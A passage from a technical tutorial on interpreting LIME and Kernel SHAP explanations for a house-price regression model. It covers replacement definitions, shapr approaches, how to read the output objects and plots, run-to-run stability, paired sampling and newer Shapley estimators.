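The attributions have the same total under both definitions because the empty and full coalitions have the same values. Under conditional replacement, whichever column comes first in the order supplies all the information, so the Shapley average splits the credit equally. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

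Independent replacement has the advantage of describing the model's function. If the tax office corrected its figure to 70, this model's prediction would not change, and an attribution of 0 reflects that. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden column needs independent replacement, because conditional replacement could hide the model's reliance on that column by sharing its credit with correlated ones.

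The case for conditional replacement becomes clear with a different model:

price = 8 × x₁ − 4 × x₂

Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, this model gives the same price as the first one for every real house, and no test on real data could tell them apart. Independent replacement nevertheless assigns +240 to x₁ and −120 to x₂, because it evaluates the model on a house whose area is 80 in one column and 50 in the other, for which the model predicts a price of 440. A reader would conclude from the −120 that a larger official area lowers the price. Conditional replacement gives +60 and +60 for both models.

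Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *shapr* that a model's output for combinations of feature values that were absent from its training data has little practical relevance, and that independent replacement can mislead when features are strongly dependent. They attribute the method's continued popularity to simpler computation and easy-to-use software.

The choice depends on whether the reader wants to know how the function behaves or how each known fact changes the expected prediction. A developer debugging a model will usually want the first. Someone who asks which facts about a house suggest a high price may prefer the second, if the conditional averages can be estimated well. When the correlated columns describe the same thing, grouping them removes the need to choose. If x₁ and x₂ switch together as one feature called floor area, that feature gets +120 under either definition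 and for both models. Grouping columns in shap requires the `DenseData` object that alibi uses for one-hot columns.

### Conditional replacement with shapr

Conditional replacement is hard because the data rarely contain many houses that match the explained one on several features at once. The software has to estimate what the missing features would probably be, for every coalition. The R package shapr specializes in this and has a Python version, shaprpy. A basic call in R needs five inputs:

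```r
library(shapr)
ex <- explain(model = model, x_explain = x_explain,
              x_train = x_train, approach = "ctree",
              phi0 = mean(y_train))
```

The package does not compute the base value from a background. The user sets it with `phi0`, and Jullum and colleagues recommend the average of the training responses. The `approach` setting chooses the method of estimation:

| Approach | How it fills in the missing features |
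|---|---|
| `"independence"` | random training rows, as in Kernel SHAP |
| `"empirical"` | training rows, weighted by their similarity to the explained row on the known features |
| `"gaussian"`, `"copula"` | samples from a fitted normal distribution, or from each column's own distribution with normal-type dependence |
| `"ctree"` | rows from the same leaf of a tree that predicts the missing features from the known ones |
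| `"vaeac"` | samples from one neural network trained for all coalitions |
| `"categorical"` | probabilities counted from the data, if all features are categories |
| `"regression_separate"`, `"regression_surrogate"` | no filling in: a regression predicts the model's output from the known features |

The `"ctree"` approach suits mixed or irregular data but fits a separate tree for each coalition, which becomes impractical with many features. Assuming a normal distribution is faster but works well only if the data roughly follow one. Shapr can also use different approaches for small and large coalitions, or explain groups of features.

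Because the correct conditional values are unknown for real data, the package reports a score called MSEv. This is the squared difference between the model's prediction for a row and a coalition's estimated value for that row, averaged over coalitions and rows. A lower score suggests better estimates. The score can only rank the approaches, since nobody knows the lowest achievable value, and errors in different coalitions may cancel out in the final attributions.

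Jullum and colleagues compared `"independence"` and `"ctree"` on a regression model that predicts daily bicycle rentals from seven features, including temperature and felt temperature, which are nearly identical. Across the 146 days they explained, `"ctree"` scored clearly better. For the fifth day, it assigned −845 rentals to temperature and −1,168 to felt temperature, against a base value of 4,537. Both numbers reflect the same cold day, so a reader should add them before comparing them with the values for wind or humidity.

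The score does not show which of the two definitions to choose, because it measures how well each approach estimates conditional values, which independent replacement is not meant to estimate. *RelShap* (2026) avoids impossible rows in another way, by restricting both the background rows and the coalitions to combinations that are consistent with known relationships between the features. It then calculates Shapley values from the remaining rows and coalitions.

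## Reading the returned values and plots

Both packages return numbers and can plot them. For the example house, LIME with its default bins gives coefficients of about 67.7, 51.0 and 50.0, and Kernel SHAP with the two background houses gives attributions of 22, 42 and 30. The two charts look similar, but a bar of the same length has a different meaning in each.

### LIME's Explanation object

`explain_instance` returns an `Explanation` object, which the earlier code stored as `exp`. Its `as_list` method gives one pair per feature, with the largest coefficient (ignoring the sign) first. Apart from random variation, the pairs for the house are:

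```python
exp.as_list()
# [('50.00 < area <= 75.00', 67.7),
#  ('location > 75.00', 51.0),
#  ('age <= 25.00', 50.0)]
```

The label in each pair is a condition that the house meets. The first pair means that the surrogate model's price is 67.7 higher for houses with an area between 50 and 75 than for houses with any other area, with the other two indicators unchanged. If the user turns off binning, the label is `area` and the number is a slope per standard deviation, so the label shows which kind of number follows.

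LIME rounds the bin borders in its labels to two decimals, which can make a label useless. For example, if a column records lot sizes in square kilometers, with quartiles of 0.0004, 0.0006 and 0.0009, the label for a middle bin is `0.00 < lot <= 0.00`. Recording the column in square meters avoids this.

Because `as_list` sorts by size, a pair's position does not identify its feature. The `as_map` method uses column numbers instead:

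```python
exp.as_map()
# {0: [(0, -67.7), (1, -51.0), (2, -50.0)],
#  1: [(0, 67.7), (1, 51.0), (2, 50.0)]}
```

`exp.as_map()` returns the same dictionary as `exp.local_exp`. Its keys are left over from classification, where each one stands for a class. In regression mode, key 1 holds the real coefficients and key 0 holds the same coefficients with the opposite sign. A user who reads key 0 by mistake gets an explanation in which a good location lowers the price, and no warning appears. The intercept has the same sign under both keys, so combining it with the coefficients under key 0 gives a meaningless price: 157.8 − 168.7 = −10.9. The `as_list` method is safe because it ignores the label argument for regression explanations, according to the LIME documentation.

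Code that needs the coefficients in column order should therefore start from key 1. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, part of a Python library that wraps several explanation methods, sorts `local_exp[1]` by column number and keeps only the coefficients. This works as long as LIME has kept every feature. If a limit of two features made LIME drop location, the second number in the list would belong to age. Looking up each column by its number avoids the problem:

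```python
weights = dict(exp.as_map()[1])
by_column = [weights.get(j, 0.0) for j in range(len(names))]
```

### Intercept, local prediction and score

Four more numbers in the object help a reader judge the coefficients:

| Attribute | Value for the house | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `exp.intercept[1]` | 157.8 | the surrogate's price for a house that shares no bin with this one |
| `exp.local_pred[0]` | 326.4 | the surrogate's price for this house, which is the intercept plus the coefficients |
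| `exp.predicted_value` | 294 | the model's price for this house |
| `exp.score` | 0.14 | the surrogate's weighted R-squared on the perturbed samples |

Unlike Kernel SHAP's base value, LIME's intercept is not the average price, which is 200 for this model. Setting `verbose=True` when building the explainer makes LIME print the intercept, the local model's prediction and the original model's prediction. The printout labels the original model's prediction `Right`, but the house may have sold for a different price.

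The score measures how closely the surrogate follows the regression model, but people can also mistake it for the model's accuracy. Its calculation doesn't use the real sale prices, so a model that predicts them badly can score 0.99 if its output is close to a straight line. The house-price formula scores 0.14 with bins, although LIME queried it without any noise or error.

LIME's charts leave out the intercept, the surrogate's prediction and the score. A report that includes one of these charts should print the three numbers beside it. Otherwise the reader cannot know that the surrogate misses this house's price by 32.4.

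### LIME's bar chart

`exp.as_pyplot_figure()` draws one horizontal bar per pair, with the largest at the top. Bars are green for positive coefficients and red for negative ones. The example house has three green bars, whose lengths are the coefficients in thousands of dollars.

A tempting way to read the bars comes from text classification. The README file of LIME suggests applying the weights to the prediction: if someone deletes two words from a document, the predicted probability should fall by roughly the sum of their weights. For the house, the same reading would subtract 67.7 from 294 if the area left its bin. The next table compares this with the model's average price when one feature moves to the other three bins and the other two features keep this house's values:

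| Feature that leaves its bin | 294 minus the coefficient | Model's average price |
|---|---|---|
| area | 226.3 | 250.0 |
| location | 243.0 | 236.3 |
| age | 244.0 | 251.5 |

The reading is roughly right for location and age but poor for area, where the true average fall is 44, not 67.7. Leaving a bin can also mean many different changes, unlike deleting a word. The house would cost 78 with an area of 10 and 462 with an area of 90, but the bar for area is the same in both cases.

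A bar is also not a share of the prediction. Dividing 67.7 by 294 gives 23%, but area does not account for 23% of the price in any useful sense. The three coefficients add up to 168.7, and the rest of the surrogate's price is the intercept, which is not attributed to any feature.

LIME's notes for contributors list regression among the unfinished work because features with different scales make the output "really hard to interpret". The default bins partly solve this problem by making every coefficient a difference in price between two groups of houses, but the reader has to keep the groups in mind.

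### The notebook display

`exp.show_in_notebook()` draws a version with three panels, and `exp.save_to_file("house.html")` saves the same display as a web page. Under some versions of IPython, `show_in_notebook()` may fail because LIME imports a function from an old location. Passing `exp.as_html()` to `IPython.display.HTML` avoids that import.

The left panel shows the model's prediction as a partly filled bar, on a scale from the lowest to the highest prediction for the perturbed samples. For the example house, these are a little above −50 and a little over 500 in a typical run. The negative price comes from an artificial old house with almost no floor area. The bar is about 60% full, but the model gives a lower price to about 75% of houses, so the fill does not show the house's percentile. The fill depends on two extreme samples, so it can change from run to run while the prediction stays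 at 294.

The middle panel shows the coefficients as bars, blue on the left under the heading "negative" and orange on the right under "positive". These headings refer only to the sign. The number beside each bar omits the sign, so a coefficient of −50 appears as 50.00 on the left. Anyone who copies the numbers into a table has to restore the minus signs.

The scale of this panel always runs to at least 1. If the prediction function returned prices in millions of dollars, the three coefficients would be 0.068, 0.051 and 0.050. The longest bar would fill only 7% of its half of the panel, and the numbers would be rounded to 0.07, 0.05 and 0.05. Returning prices in thousands of dollars solves both problems. The `as_pyplot_figure` chart fits its axis to the data but doesn't print numbers on its bars.

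The right panel is a table of the house's feature values, with 55.00 for area, 90.00 for location and 20.00 for age. A categorical feature appears as `heating=gas` with the value `True`. The color of each row shows only the sign of its coefficient, so coefficients of 0.1 and 67.7 have the same shade of orange. By default, the table lists only the features that LIME kept, and `show_in_notebook(show_all=True)` adds the others.

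### What Kernel SHAP returns

Kernel SHAP's `shap_values` method returns only the attributions. The base value is in a separate place, `explainer.expected_value`. Calling the explainer directly puts both into one object, together with the explained rows:

```python
explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(
    house_price, background, feature_names=names)
explanation = explainer(row.reshape(1, 3))

explanation.values         # array([[22., 42., 30.]])
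explanation.base_values    # array([200.])
explanation.data           # array([[55., 90., 20.]])
```

The attributions are in column order. The `feature_names` argument supplies the plot labels, but if the background data are a pandas DataFrame, shap uses its column names instead.

These shapes are for a prediction function that returns a vector. If it returns a matrix, the attributions gain a last axis for the outputs, and the base value becomes one number per output. Version 0.45.0 ended the list format for such functions. Since then, the SHAP documentation has mentioned only one case in which `shap_values` still returns a list, which is a model with several separate inputs, such as an image and a table. `explanation[0, :, 0]` selects the first house and the first output, and it can be plotted in the same way as `explanation[0]` for a vector output.

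The plot functions differ in what they accept:

| Function | Input for one house | Result if the input has several houses |
|---|---|---|
| `shap.plots.waterfall` | `explanation[0]` | an error |
| `shap.plots.force` | `explanation[0]`, or the base value and `values[0]` | the houses side by side |
| `shap.plots.bar` | `explanation[0]` | average absolute attributions |

A fourth function, `shap.plots.beeswarm`, summarizes many rows by drawing one dot per house for each feature.

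A user who has only the array from `shap_values` can build the object by hand:

```python
one = shap.Explanation(
    values=values[0], base_values=explainer.expected_value,
    data=row, feature_names=names)
shap.plots.waterfall(one)
```

None of these functions calls the model, so the final prediction on a waterfall or force plot is the sum of the base value and attributions that the user supplied. If someone entered 0 as the base value for this house, the plot would end at 94 and nothing on it would show the mistake. The user therefore has to compare the final number with the model's own prediction.

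### The waterfall plot

`shap.plots.waterfall(explanation[0])` draws the sum 200 + 22 + 30 + 42 = 294 as a staircase. The plot puts the largest attribution at the top, so the calculation starts at the bottom:

1. The axis at the bottom marks the base value, with the label `E[f(X)]`, at 200.
2. The lowest bar, for area, runs from 200 to 222 and carries the label +22.
3. The bar for age runs from 222 to 252, with the label +30.
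4. The bar for location runs from 252 to 294, with the label +42.
5. The label `f(x)` at the top marks the prediction, 294.

A bar's length is the size of the attribution. Red bars point right for features that raise the prediction, and blue bars point left for features that lower it. The gray text beside each name, such as `55 =` before area, is the house's value for that feature.

The intermediate totals in the plot are running sums of attributions, not prices of any house. After the first bar the total is 222, whereas the model's average price is 220 when only area has switched from its background values. After the second bar the total is 252, and the matching average price is 250. Each attribution is an average over all orders of switching, so the running total need not agree with any single order. The bars are ordered only by size, not by any sequence in the model or in time.

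The labels at the two ends of the plot, f(x) and E[f(X)], also need care. shapviz's *SHAP Waterfall Plot*, the code for this kind of chart in an R plotting package, describes f(x) as the prediction "on the SHAP scale". If a model predicts log prices and the function does not undo the logarithm, the top of the plot for a $294,000 house shows 5.68. Similarly, the example in SHAP's *waterfall plot* explains a classifier in log-odds, so a negative total means a probability below one half. E[f(X)] is the average prediction over the background data, which here is two invented houses. It is not generally the average sale price.

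The plot has at most ten rows by default. The SHAP example has 12 features, so the plot shows nine of them and combines the three smallest into a single bar. That bar shows the sum of their attributions, so +4 and −4 would cancel, and a short combined bar does not mean that the hidden features are unimportant. Some of them may also have attributions of exactly 0 because of the ten-feature limit in `shap_values`. Setting `max_display=20` shows up to 20 rows but does not restore features that the explainer discarded.

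The R version accepts several rows and averages their attributions. Suppose a user selects the example house and a second house that differs only in its area of 45. Area's attribution is +22 for the first house and −22 for the second, so the averaged plot shows 0 for area. It also shows +40 for location, +30 for age and a prediction of 270. A reader could conclude that area played no part in either predicted price. The missing gray text for area is one clue that the houses differ in area, because shapviz prints a feature's value only if the selected rows share it.

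### The force plot

The force plot puts the same sum on a single line. It can take the `explanation[0]` object or the older pair of a base value and an array, and the documentation of SHAP recommends the object:

```python
shap.plots.force(explanation[0], matplotlib=True)
```

Without `matplotlib=True`, the function draws an interactive version, which needs `shap.initjs()` in a notebook. Features that raise the prediction form a chain of red segments to its left, and features that lower it form a blue chain to its right. The largest segment of each color is next to the prediction. For the example house, the red segments for area, age and location run from 200 to 294, and there are no blue segments.

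The red chain starts at the base value only when no attribution is negative, as in this unusually simple example. With a row of zeros as background, the base value is 50 and the attributions are +214.5, +49.5 and −20, so the red chain runs from 30 to 294 and the blue segment from 294 to 314. A reader who measures the red chain from the base value would get 244, the net effect of all three features, and mistake it for the total of the positive attributions, which is 264.

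The length of a segment is again an attribution, but the text under it is the feature's value, such as `location = 90`. The plot doesn't show the attribution as a number, so a reader can mistake the 90 for the contribution, which is 42. The static version also hides the label of any feature that makes up less than 5% of the total absolute attribution, because its `contribution_threshold` is 0.05 by default. With many features, a large part of the line can be unlabeled.

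In the older form of the call, the function treats a two-dimensional array as having one row per house and one column per feature. If the prediction function returned an (n, 1) array, `values[0]` has the shape (3, 1), so the function would treat it as three houses with one feature each.

### The bar plot

`shap.plots.bar(explanation[0])` draws the attributions as separate bars from zero, with +42 for location, +30 for age and +22 for area. It is the easiest of the three plots to scan, but also the easiest to confuse with LIME's chart. It omits the base value (200) and the prediction (294), so the reader cannot see that the bars add up to the difference between them, 94, and not to the whole price.

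The index `[0]` matters even if the object contains a single house. Without it, the function draws the mean absolute attribution of each feature, as it would for a whole dataset. With the row of zeros as background, age's attribution of −20 would appear as +20. The main indication that the minus sign was dropped is the axis label, which changes from "SHAP value" to "mean(|SHAP value|)".

Percentages work a little better here than for LIME, because the attributions add up to a known amount, but dollar amounts are clearer. Location accounts for 42 of the 94, which is 45% of the difference from the average price, not 45% of the price itself. Percentages become awkward when the attributions have both signs. Against the row of zeros, for example, the shares of the difference are 88%, 20% and −8%.

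### Small bars and what-if questions

People often use these charts to decide what to change. Area has the shortest bar in all three of the SHAP plots, so an owner might think that enlarging the house would do the least for its predicted price. The model can answer that question directly, since the user only has to change a value and call the prediction function again:

| Change to the house | LIME coefficient | Kernel SHAP attribution | Change in the predicted price |
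|---|---|---|---|
| area from 55 to 65 | +67.7 | +22 | +48 |
| location from 90 to 100 | +51.0 | +42 | +11 |
| age from 20 to 10 | +50.0 | +30 | +10 |

Ten more units of area add more than four times as much to the prediction as ten more points for location. Area's SHAP bar is short only because this house's area is close to the average. LIME ranks area first, but its coefficient of +67.7 doesn't predict the effect of ten more units either, since areas of 55 and 65 fall in the same bin.

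The last column is only the model's estimate for a different row. An owner who wants to know whether building an extension would pay for itself would get better evidence from a builder's quote and a few recent sales of larger houses nearby.

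## Checking that an explanation is repeatable

Running LIME or Kernel SHAP twice with the same settings can give different attributions, because LIME always draws its perturbed samples at random and Kernel SHAP draws coalitions at random when there are too many to evaluate. The attributions can also change if another analyst chooses a different kernel width or background sample, even if each choice gives the same result on every run.

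An explanation can stay the same across repeated runs but change with the background data. For the example house, Kernel SHAP gives the same attributions on every run with the same background data, but the attribution for area has a standard deviation of about 12.7 across random backgrounds of 100 houses.

### Twenty runs with different seeds

Setting `random_state` lets another person reproduce a published explanation, but it only repeats the same random draw. To see how much the draw matters, the user has to change the seed:

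```python
def lime_run(seed, num_samples=5000, width=None):
    explainer = LimeTabularExplainer(
        train, mode="regression", feature_names=names,
        kernel_width=width, random_state=seed)
    exp = explainer.explain_instance(
        row, house_price, num_features=len(names),
        num_samples=num_samples)
    weights = dict(exp.as_map()[1])
    return [weights.get(j, 0.0) for j in range(len(names))]

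runs = np.array([lime_run(seed) for seed in range(20)])
mean, spread = runs.mean(axis=0), runs.std(axis=0, ddof=1)

order = np.argsort(-np.abs(mean))
same = (np.argsort(-np.abs(runs), axis=1) == order).all(axis=1)
same.mean()      # share of runs that rank the features like the mean
```

The function builds a new explainer for each run because a LIME explainer does not reset its random number generator between calls. A reused explainer gives different coefficients for the same row, depending on how many rows it has already processed.

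Twenty runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 16%. For the example house, the user should expect roughly these values:

| Samples per run | Area (67.7) | Location (51.0) | Age (50.0) | Runs that rank age above location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±2.5 | ±3.9 | ±3.6 | 42% |
| 20,000 | ±1.2 | ±1.9 | ±1.8 | 35% |
| 80,000 | ±0.6 | ±1.0 | ±0.9 | 22% |

Using four times as many samples halves the spread between runs. Area comes first in nearly every run even with 5,000 samples, but location and age are so close that it would take around 370,000 samples to rank them the same way in 95% of runs. It is sensible to report them as tied. Using more samples is worthwhile when a ranking that matters to the reader is unstable and the gap between the features is large enough for the extra samples to settle their order.

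The mean of the 20 runs can also be used as the explanation. Its spread is about 4.5 times smaller than that of a single run, which matches the precision of one run with 100,000 samples.

### LIME's kernel width

The same function can test the effect of settings such as kernel width. For the house-price model, halving the default width of 1.3 changes the coefficient for area from 67.7 to 71.2, and doubling it changes the coefficient to 66.9. Neither change would alter how anyone reads the explanation.

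Other models are more sensitive to the kernel width. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regression, a smooth nonlinear model, on a dataset of wines. They explained one prediction at many kernel widths, with 100 repetitions and 1,000 samples per run. Of the four coefficients they plotted, one changed sign as the width grew. A user could therefore conclude that the same feature raised or lowered the prediction, depending on the width.

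A small change to the house example shows how this can happen. Suppose that extra area raises the price only in good locations:

price = 300 + 0.05 × A × (Q − 60)

The explained house has a location score of 90, so each extra unit of area adds 1.5 to its price. LIME gives these coefficients for area:

| Kernel width | Area's coefficient | Spread over seeds, 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10.7 | ±2.3 |
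| 1.3 (default) | −5.8 | ±1.9 |
| very large | −8.3 | ±2.0 |

At LIME's default kernel width, samples whose location scores differ from this house's get so much weight that the weighted average score is about 53, where extra area lowers the price. The area coefficient is negative in almost every run, so repeating the explanation with 20 seeds would make it look reliable. But it describes houses in general and has the wrong sign for this house.

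Garreau and von Luxburg advise keeping the width large and consider the default satisfactory. At large widths the coefficients settle at fixed values, whereas at very small widths they vanished in the wine experiment. This happens partly because a narrow kernel gives the samples so little total weight that the final regression's penalty on large coefficients outweighs them. For the three-feature house, a width of 0.3 roughly halves every coefficient, and with ten features even a width of 0.5 brings them close to 0. When the width is below 1, the number of samples their theorem requires also grows quickly with the number of features.

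A large kernel width in LIME gives repeatable coefficients that may not describe the model near the instance being explained, while a small width needs far more samples to be repeatable. A practical compromise is to run LIME at half the default width, at the default and at twice the default, with 20 seeds each. If a feature's coefficient changes sign between widths, and the change is larger than the spread across seeds, the feature's effect probably depends on other features, and the report should say so instead of choosing one of the three results. The surrogate's R-squared is not enough to choose a width, because when LIME bins the features, R-squared also depends on how much the predicted price varies inside each bin.

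Several variants of LIME try to avoid the trade-off. DLIME replaces the random samples with training rows from the explained row's cluster, so every run gives the same result, but the fit depends on how many rows the cluster contains. S-LIME uses a statistical test to decide how many samples it needs to select features stably. OptiLIME searches for the largest width at which the surrogate reaches an R-squared chosen by the user. None of them comes with the lime package.

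### When Kernel SHAP's numbers vary

For models with up to 11 features, `KernelExplainer` evaluates every coalition by default and has no sampling noise. With more features, the user can measure the noise separately from the effect of the background data:

```python
def shap_run(seed, background):
    np.random.seed(seed)
    explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(predict, background)
    return explainer.shap_values(
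        x.reshape(1, -1), l1_reg=False)[0]

seeds = range(20)
same_rows = np.array([shap_run(s, background) for s in seeds])
new_rows = np.array([
    shap_run(s, shap.sample(train, 100, random_state=s))
    for s in seeds])

same_rows.std(axis=0, ddof=1), new_rows.std(axis=0, ddof=1)
```

Here `x` is the row to explain. `KernelExplainer` uses NumPy's global random number generator, so the function sets the seed with `np.random.seed`. It also turns off shap's default limit of ten features, because random coalitions could otherwise make shap keep different features in different runs.

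The first standard deviation measures the noise from sampling coalitions alone, and the second also includes the effect of drawing new background rows. If the second is much larger than the first, extra background rows will help more than a higher `nsamples`.

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2021) tested whether sampling coalitions also shifts the attributions in a consistent direction, an error that averaging many runs would not remove. They explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times. Nearly all the error was variance, the scatter of the results around their average, rather than bias, the distance between that average and the correct values.

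They also built a version of Kernel SHAP that is provably unbiased, but its variance was far higher. On four datasets it needed between 90 and 17,000 times as many coalitions as their best estimator to reach the same accuracy. They therefore recommend the original regression.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

That best estimator is the original regression, except that whenever it draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains exactly the features the coalition leaves out.

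The house example shows why this helps. The coalition with only area is 20 above the base value, and its complement, location and age, is 70 above it. All three features together are 94 above it, so area adds 20 when it is added first and 94 − 70 = 24 when it is added last. A regression on this pair gives area the average, 22, which is its Shapley value. The pair that starts with location gives location (40 + 44) / 2 = 42, and age gets the remaining 30.

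Without pairing, two coalitions can also determine the attributions, but the result depends on which two the method draws. Drawing {area} and {location} gives attributions of 20 for area, 40 for location and 34 for age. Drawing {area, location} and {location, age} gives 24, 40 and 30.

Covert and Lee measured the benefit of pairing on 100 predictions from each of the four datasets. Without pairing, the original regression needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many coalitions for the same accuracy, and about 9 times as many on average. All four datasets were classification tasks, but the regression works the same way on a model that predicts prices.

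Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that if no more than two features interact at a time, as in the house-price formula, paired Kernel SHAP gives the exact Shapley values once it has enough different pairs to determine an answer. That can take as few as M − 1 pairs for M features. With larger interactions, some noise remains.

### How fast the noise falls

Covert and Lee observed that the variance of Kernel SHAP's estimates is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, but could not prove it for the original Kernel SHAP. Mayer and Wüthrich proved it and derived a formula for the size of the remaining error. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many coalitions.

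Their example has four features and the coalition value

v = exp(−0.5z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.8z₃ − 0.2z₄) − 1

Across 1,000 runs of Kernel SHAP at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536, the measured scatter matched the formula even at 256, and the bias was negligible. Sampling is unnecessary in practice with only four features, but using so few makes it possible to compare the estimates with the exact values.

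They also proved that pairing never increases this theoretical variance. The proof compares a number of pairs with the same number of single coalitions, so the paired method gets twice as many model predictions. Applying their formulas with equal numbers of predictions still shows a large gain in this example:

| Feature | Exact attribution | Spread with 256 single coalitions | Spread with 128 pairs |
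|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.603 | 0.021 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | +0.119 | 0.016 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | +0.945 | 0.025 | 0.0019 |
| 4 | −0.240 | 0.016 | 0.0023 |

Without pairing, the spread for the second feature is 13% of its attribution. With pairing it is under 2%.

Kernel SHAP's noise can also affect a feature that plays no part in the complicated interactions. In another example from Mayer and Wüthrich, with five features, the first two interact only with each other. Paired Kernel SHAP with 100 random samples gave the first feature −0.859 instead of −0.815, because one regression fits all the attributions together, so noise from the other three features affected the estimate. Permutation sampling, which switches the features on one at a time in a random order and then in the reverse order, gave both features their exact values after a single round. But it isn't generally more efficient. In a ten-feature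 example, Kernel SHAP was more precise for the same number of coalition values.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works for interactions of any size. They split a coalition's value into an odd part, which changes sign when the coalition is replaced by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

odd part = (value of the coalition − value of its complement) / 2

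Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The odd part is (220 − 270) / 2 = −25 for the coalition with only area, and (200 − 294) / 2 = −47 for the empty coalition. Area's attribution is the increase from −47 to −25, which is 22. With paired coalitions, the regression fits the odd and even parts separately, so errors in the even part cannot affect the attributions.

Pairing is not guaranteed to help, because half of the coalitions no longer provide independent information. But in tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset.

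### Knowing when to stop

Twenty complete reruns are a costly way to measure noise. Covert and Lee estimate it during a single run by dividing the coalitions into batches, calculating the attributions from each batch, and using the scatter between batches to work out the standard deviation of the full result. Their rule is to stop when

largest standard deviation < t × (largest attribution − smallest attribution)

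They suggest a value such as 0.01 for t. The house's attributions range from 22 to 42, so the largest standard deviation would have to fall below 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, or $200.

The square-root rate can also be used to forecast the number of coalitions needed. If the largest standard deviation is 0.5 after 2,000 coalitions, reaching 0.2 takes (0.5 / 0.2)² = 6.25 times as many, or 12,500 in total. In tests, the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and improved as the run went on.

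The rule does not guarantee a stable ranking. If three features have attributions of 100, 2 and 1.5, the run may stop with a standard deviation of almost 1, and the order of the last two would then be close to random. The standard deviation also measures only the variation from the choice of coalitions, so it can be tiny even when a different background sample would give a very different explanation.

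The R package *kernelshap* uses this rule with t = 0.005 and returns the results of the check:

```r
s <- kernelshap(model, X, bg_X = background, seed = 1)
s$SE           # standard error of every attribution
s$converged    # did each row meet the stopping rule?
s$n_iter       # number of rounds used for each row
```

The package stops after 100 rounds by default, even if a row has not met the convergence rule, so users should check `converged` before relying on the attributions. Exact results, the default for up to eight features, have no standard errors. With 12 features, the package evaluates the 156 smallest and largest of the 4,094 coalitions, which carry 56% of the total weight, and samples pairs from the rest.

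According to Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, shap already uses paired sampling. Python's `shap_values` returns no standard errors, though, so users have to rerun the explainer with different seeds to measure the remaining noise.

### Newer estimators

Much recent work tries to get more accurate Shapley values from the same number of predictions. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many estimators share the same formula for their main error, which depends on how the method samples coalitions and how closely a simpler function matches the coalitions' values. In Kernel SHAP, the simpler function is the additive surrogate, so the noise comes from interactions that a sum cannot reproduce.

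Leverage SHAP, the method of Musco and Witter, samples coalitions differently from Kernel SHAP. It picks a coalition size, with every size equally likely, then picks a random coalition of that size, and it adjusts the regression weights to match. With 20 features, 10.5% of its draws contain either one feature or 19, compared with about 30% for Kernel SHAP if it sampled purely by the Shapley kernel. In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about 50% less error than the shap library's Kernel SHAP. They also prove that its fit is close to the best possible one when the number of sampled coalitions is only slightly more than proportional to the number of features.

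*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) presents Tree MSR, which replaces the additive surrogate with an ensemble of decision trees that can represent interactions. It calculates the trees' Shapley values and corrects them using the differences between the trees' predictions and the sampled coalition values. With 40 coalitions per feature, its average squared error over eight datasets was 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few coalitions, there is too little data to fit the trees well, and Kernel SHAP is more accurate.

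Averages over datasets hide how little some models need these improvements. Taking the square root of the average squared errors gives a typical error as a share of the overall size of the attributions:

| Dataset | Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP | Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| real estate | 0.015% | 0.011% | 0.014% |
| forest fires | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| bike sharing | 5.3% | 4.4% | 2.5% |

For the real-estate model, all three methods are practically exact, so a better estimator would make no visible difference. There is more room for improvement on the bike-sharing model. For 20 features, shap's default budget is about 104 coalitions per feature, compared with 40 in this test, so its errors would usually be smaller with the default budget than they are here.

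OddSHAP, an estimator by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits only the odd part of the coalition values. It uses a tree model to find the important interactions among odd numbers of features, mainly three, and adds them to the regression. With 10,000 coalitions, its squared error was at least 6 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on every dataset and up to 62 times lower on one. The main results do not include standard Kernel SHAP, but Leverage SHAP usually beats it, so the gain over Kernel SHAP is probably larger. OddSHAP's own computing time grows with the cube of the number of coalitions, so it is most useful when the model is slow enough that its predictions take up most of the time.

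Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-Shapley*, aim for speed instead. Their method updates the attributions after each small batch of coalitions by blending the new result with the previous one, and it uses a stopping rule like Covert and Lee's. On a regression model of bicycle rentals, an explanation took 8.5 seconds, compared with 12.6 for Kernel SHAP. The two sets of attributions had a correlation of 0.96, which is high, but features of similar importance could still swap ranks.

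Pairing is the only one of these ideas implemented in both shap and *kernelshap*. The code for Tree MSR, OddSHAP and SIM-Shapley is public, but each is a separate research project. For a house-price model with a dozen features, raising `nsamples` until shap evaluates every coalition is usually simpler, and it removes the noise from sampling coalitions.

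## Comparing the two outputs

For the example house, LIME and Kernel SHAP agree that all three features raise the predicted price, but they rank the features differently:

| Feature | Default LIME | Rank | Kernel SHAP | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| area | +67.7 | 1 | +22 | 3 |
| location | +51.0 | 2 | +42 | 1 |
| age | +50.0 | 3 | +30 | 2 |

For a linear model, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that both methods score a feature by multiplying its coefficient by a difference in the feature's value. Kernel SHAP uses the difference between this house and the average house. Default LIME uses the difference between the average house in this house's bin and the average house in the other three bins.

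For age, Kernel SHAP's 30 is the difference between the house's age of 20 and the average of 50. Replacing 20 with the bin's average age of 12.5 raises the result to 37.5, and then replacing 50 with the other bins' average of 62.5 raises it to LIME's 50.

Most of the gap for area comes from using the bin's average. The house's area is 5 units above the overall average, but its bin's average is 12.5 units above. A unit of area affects the prediction about four times as much as a unit of location or age, so the larger difference is enough to move area from last place to first.

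### Converting LIME's numbers

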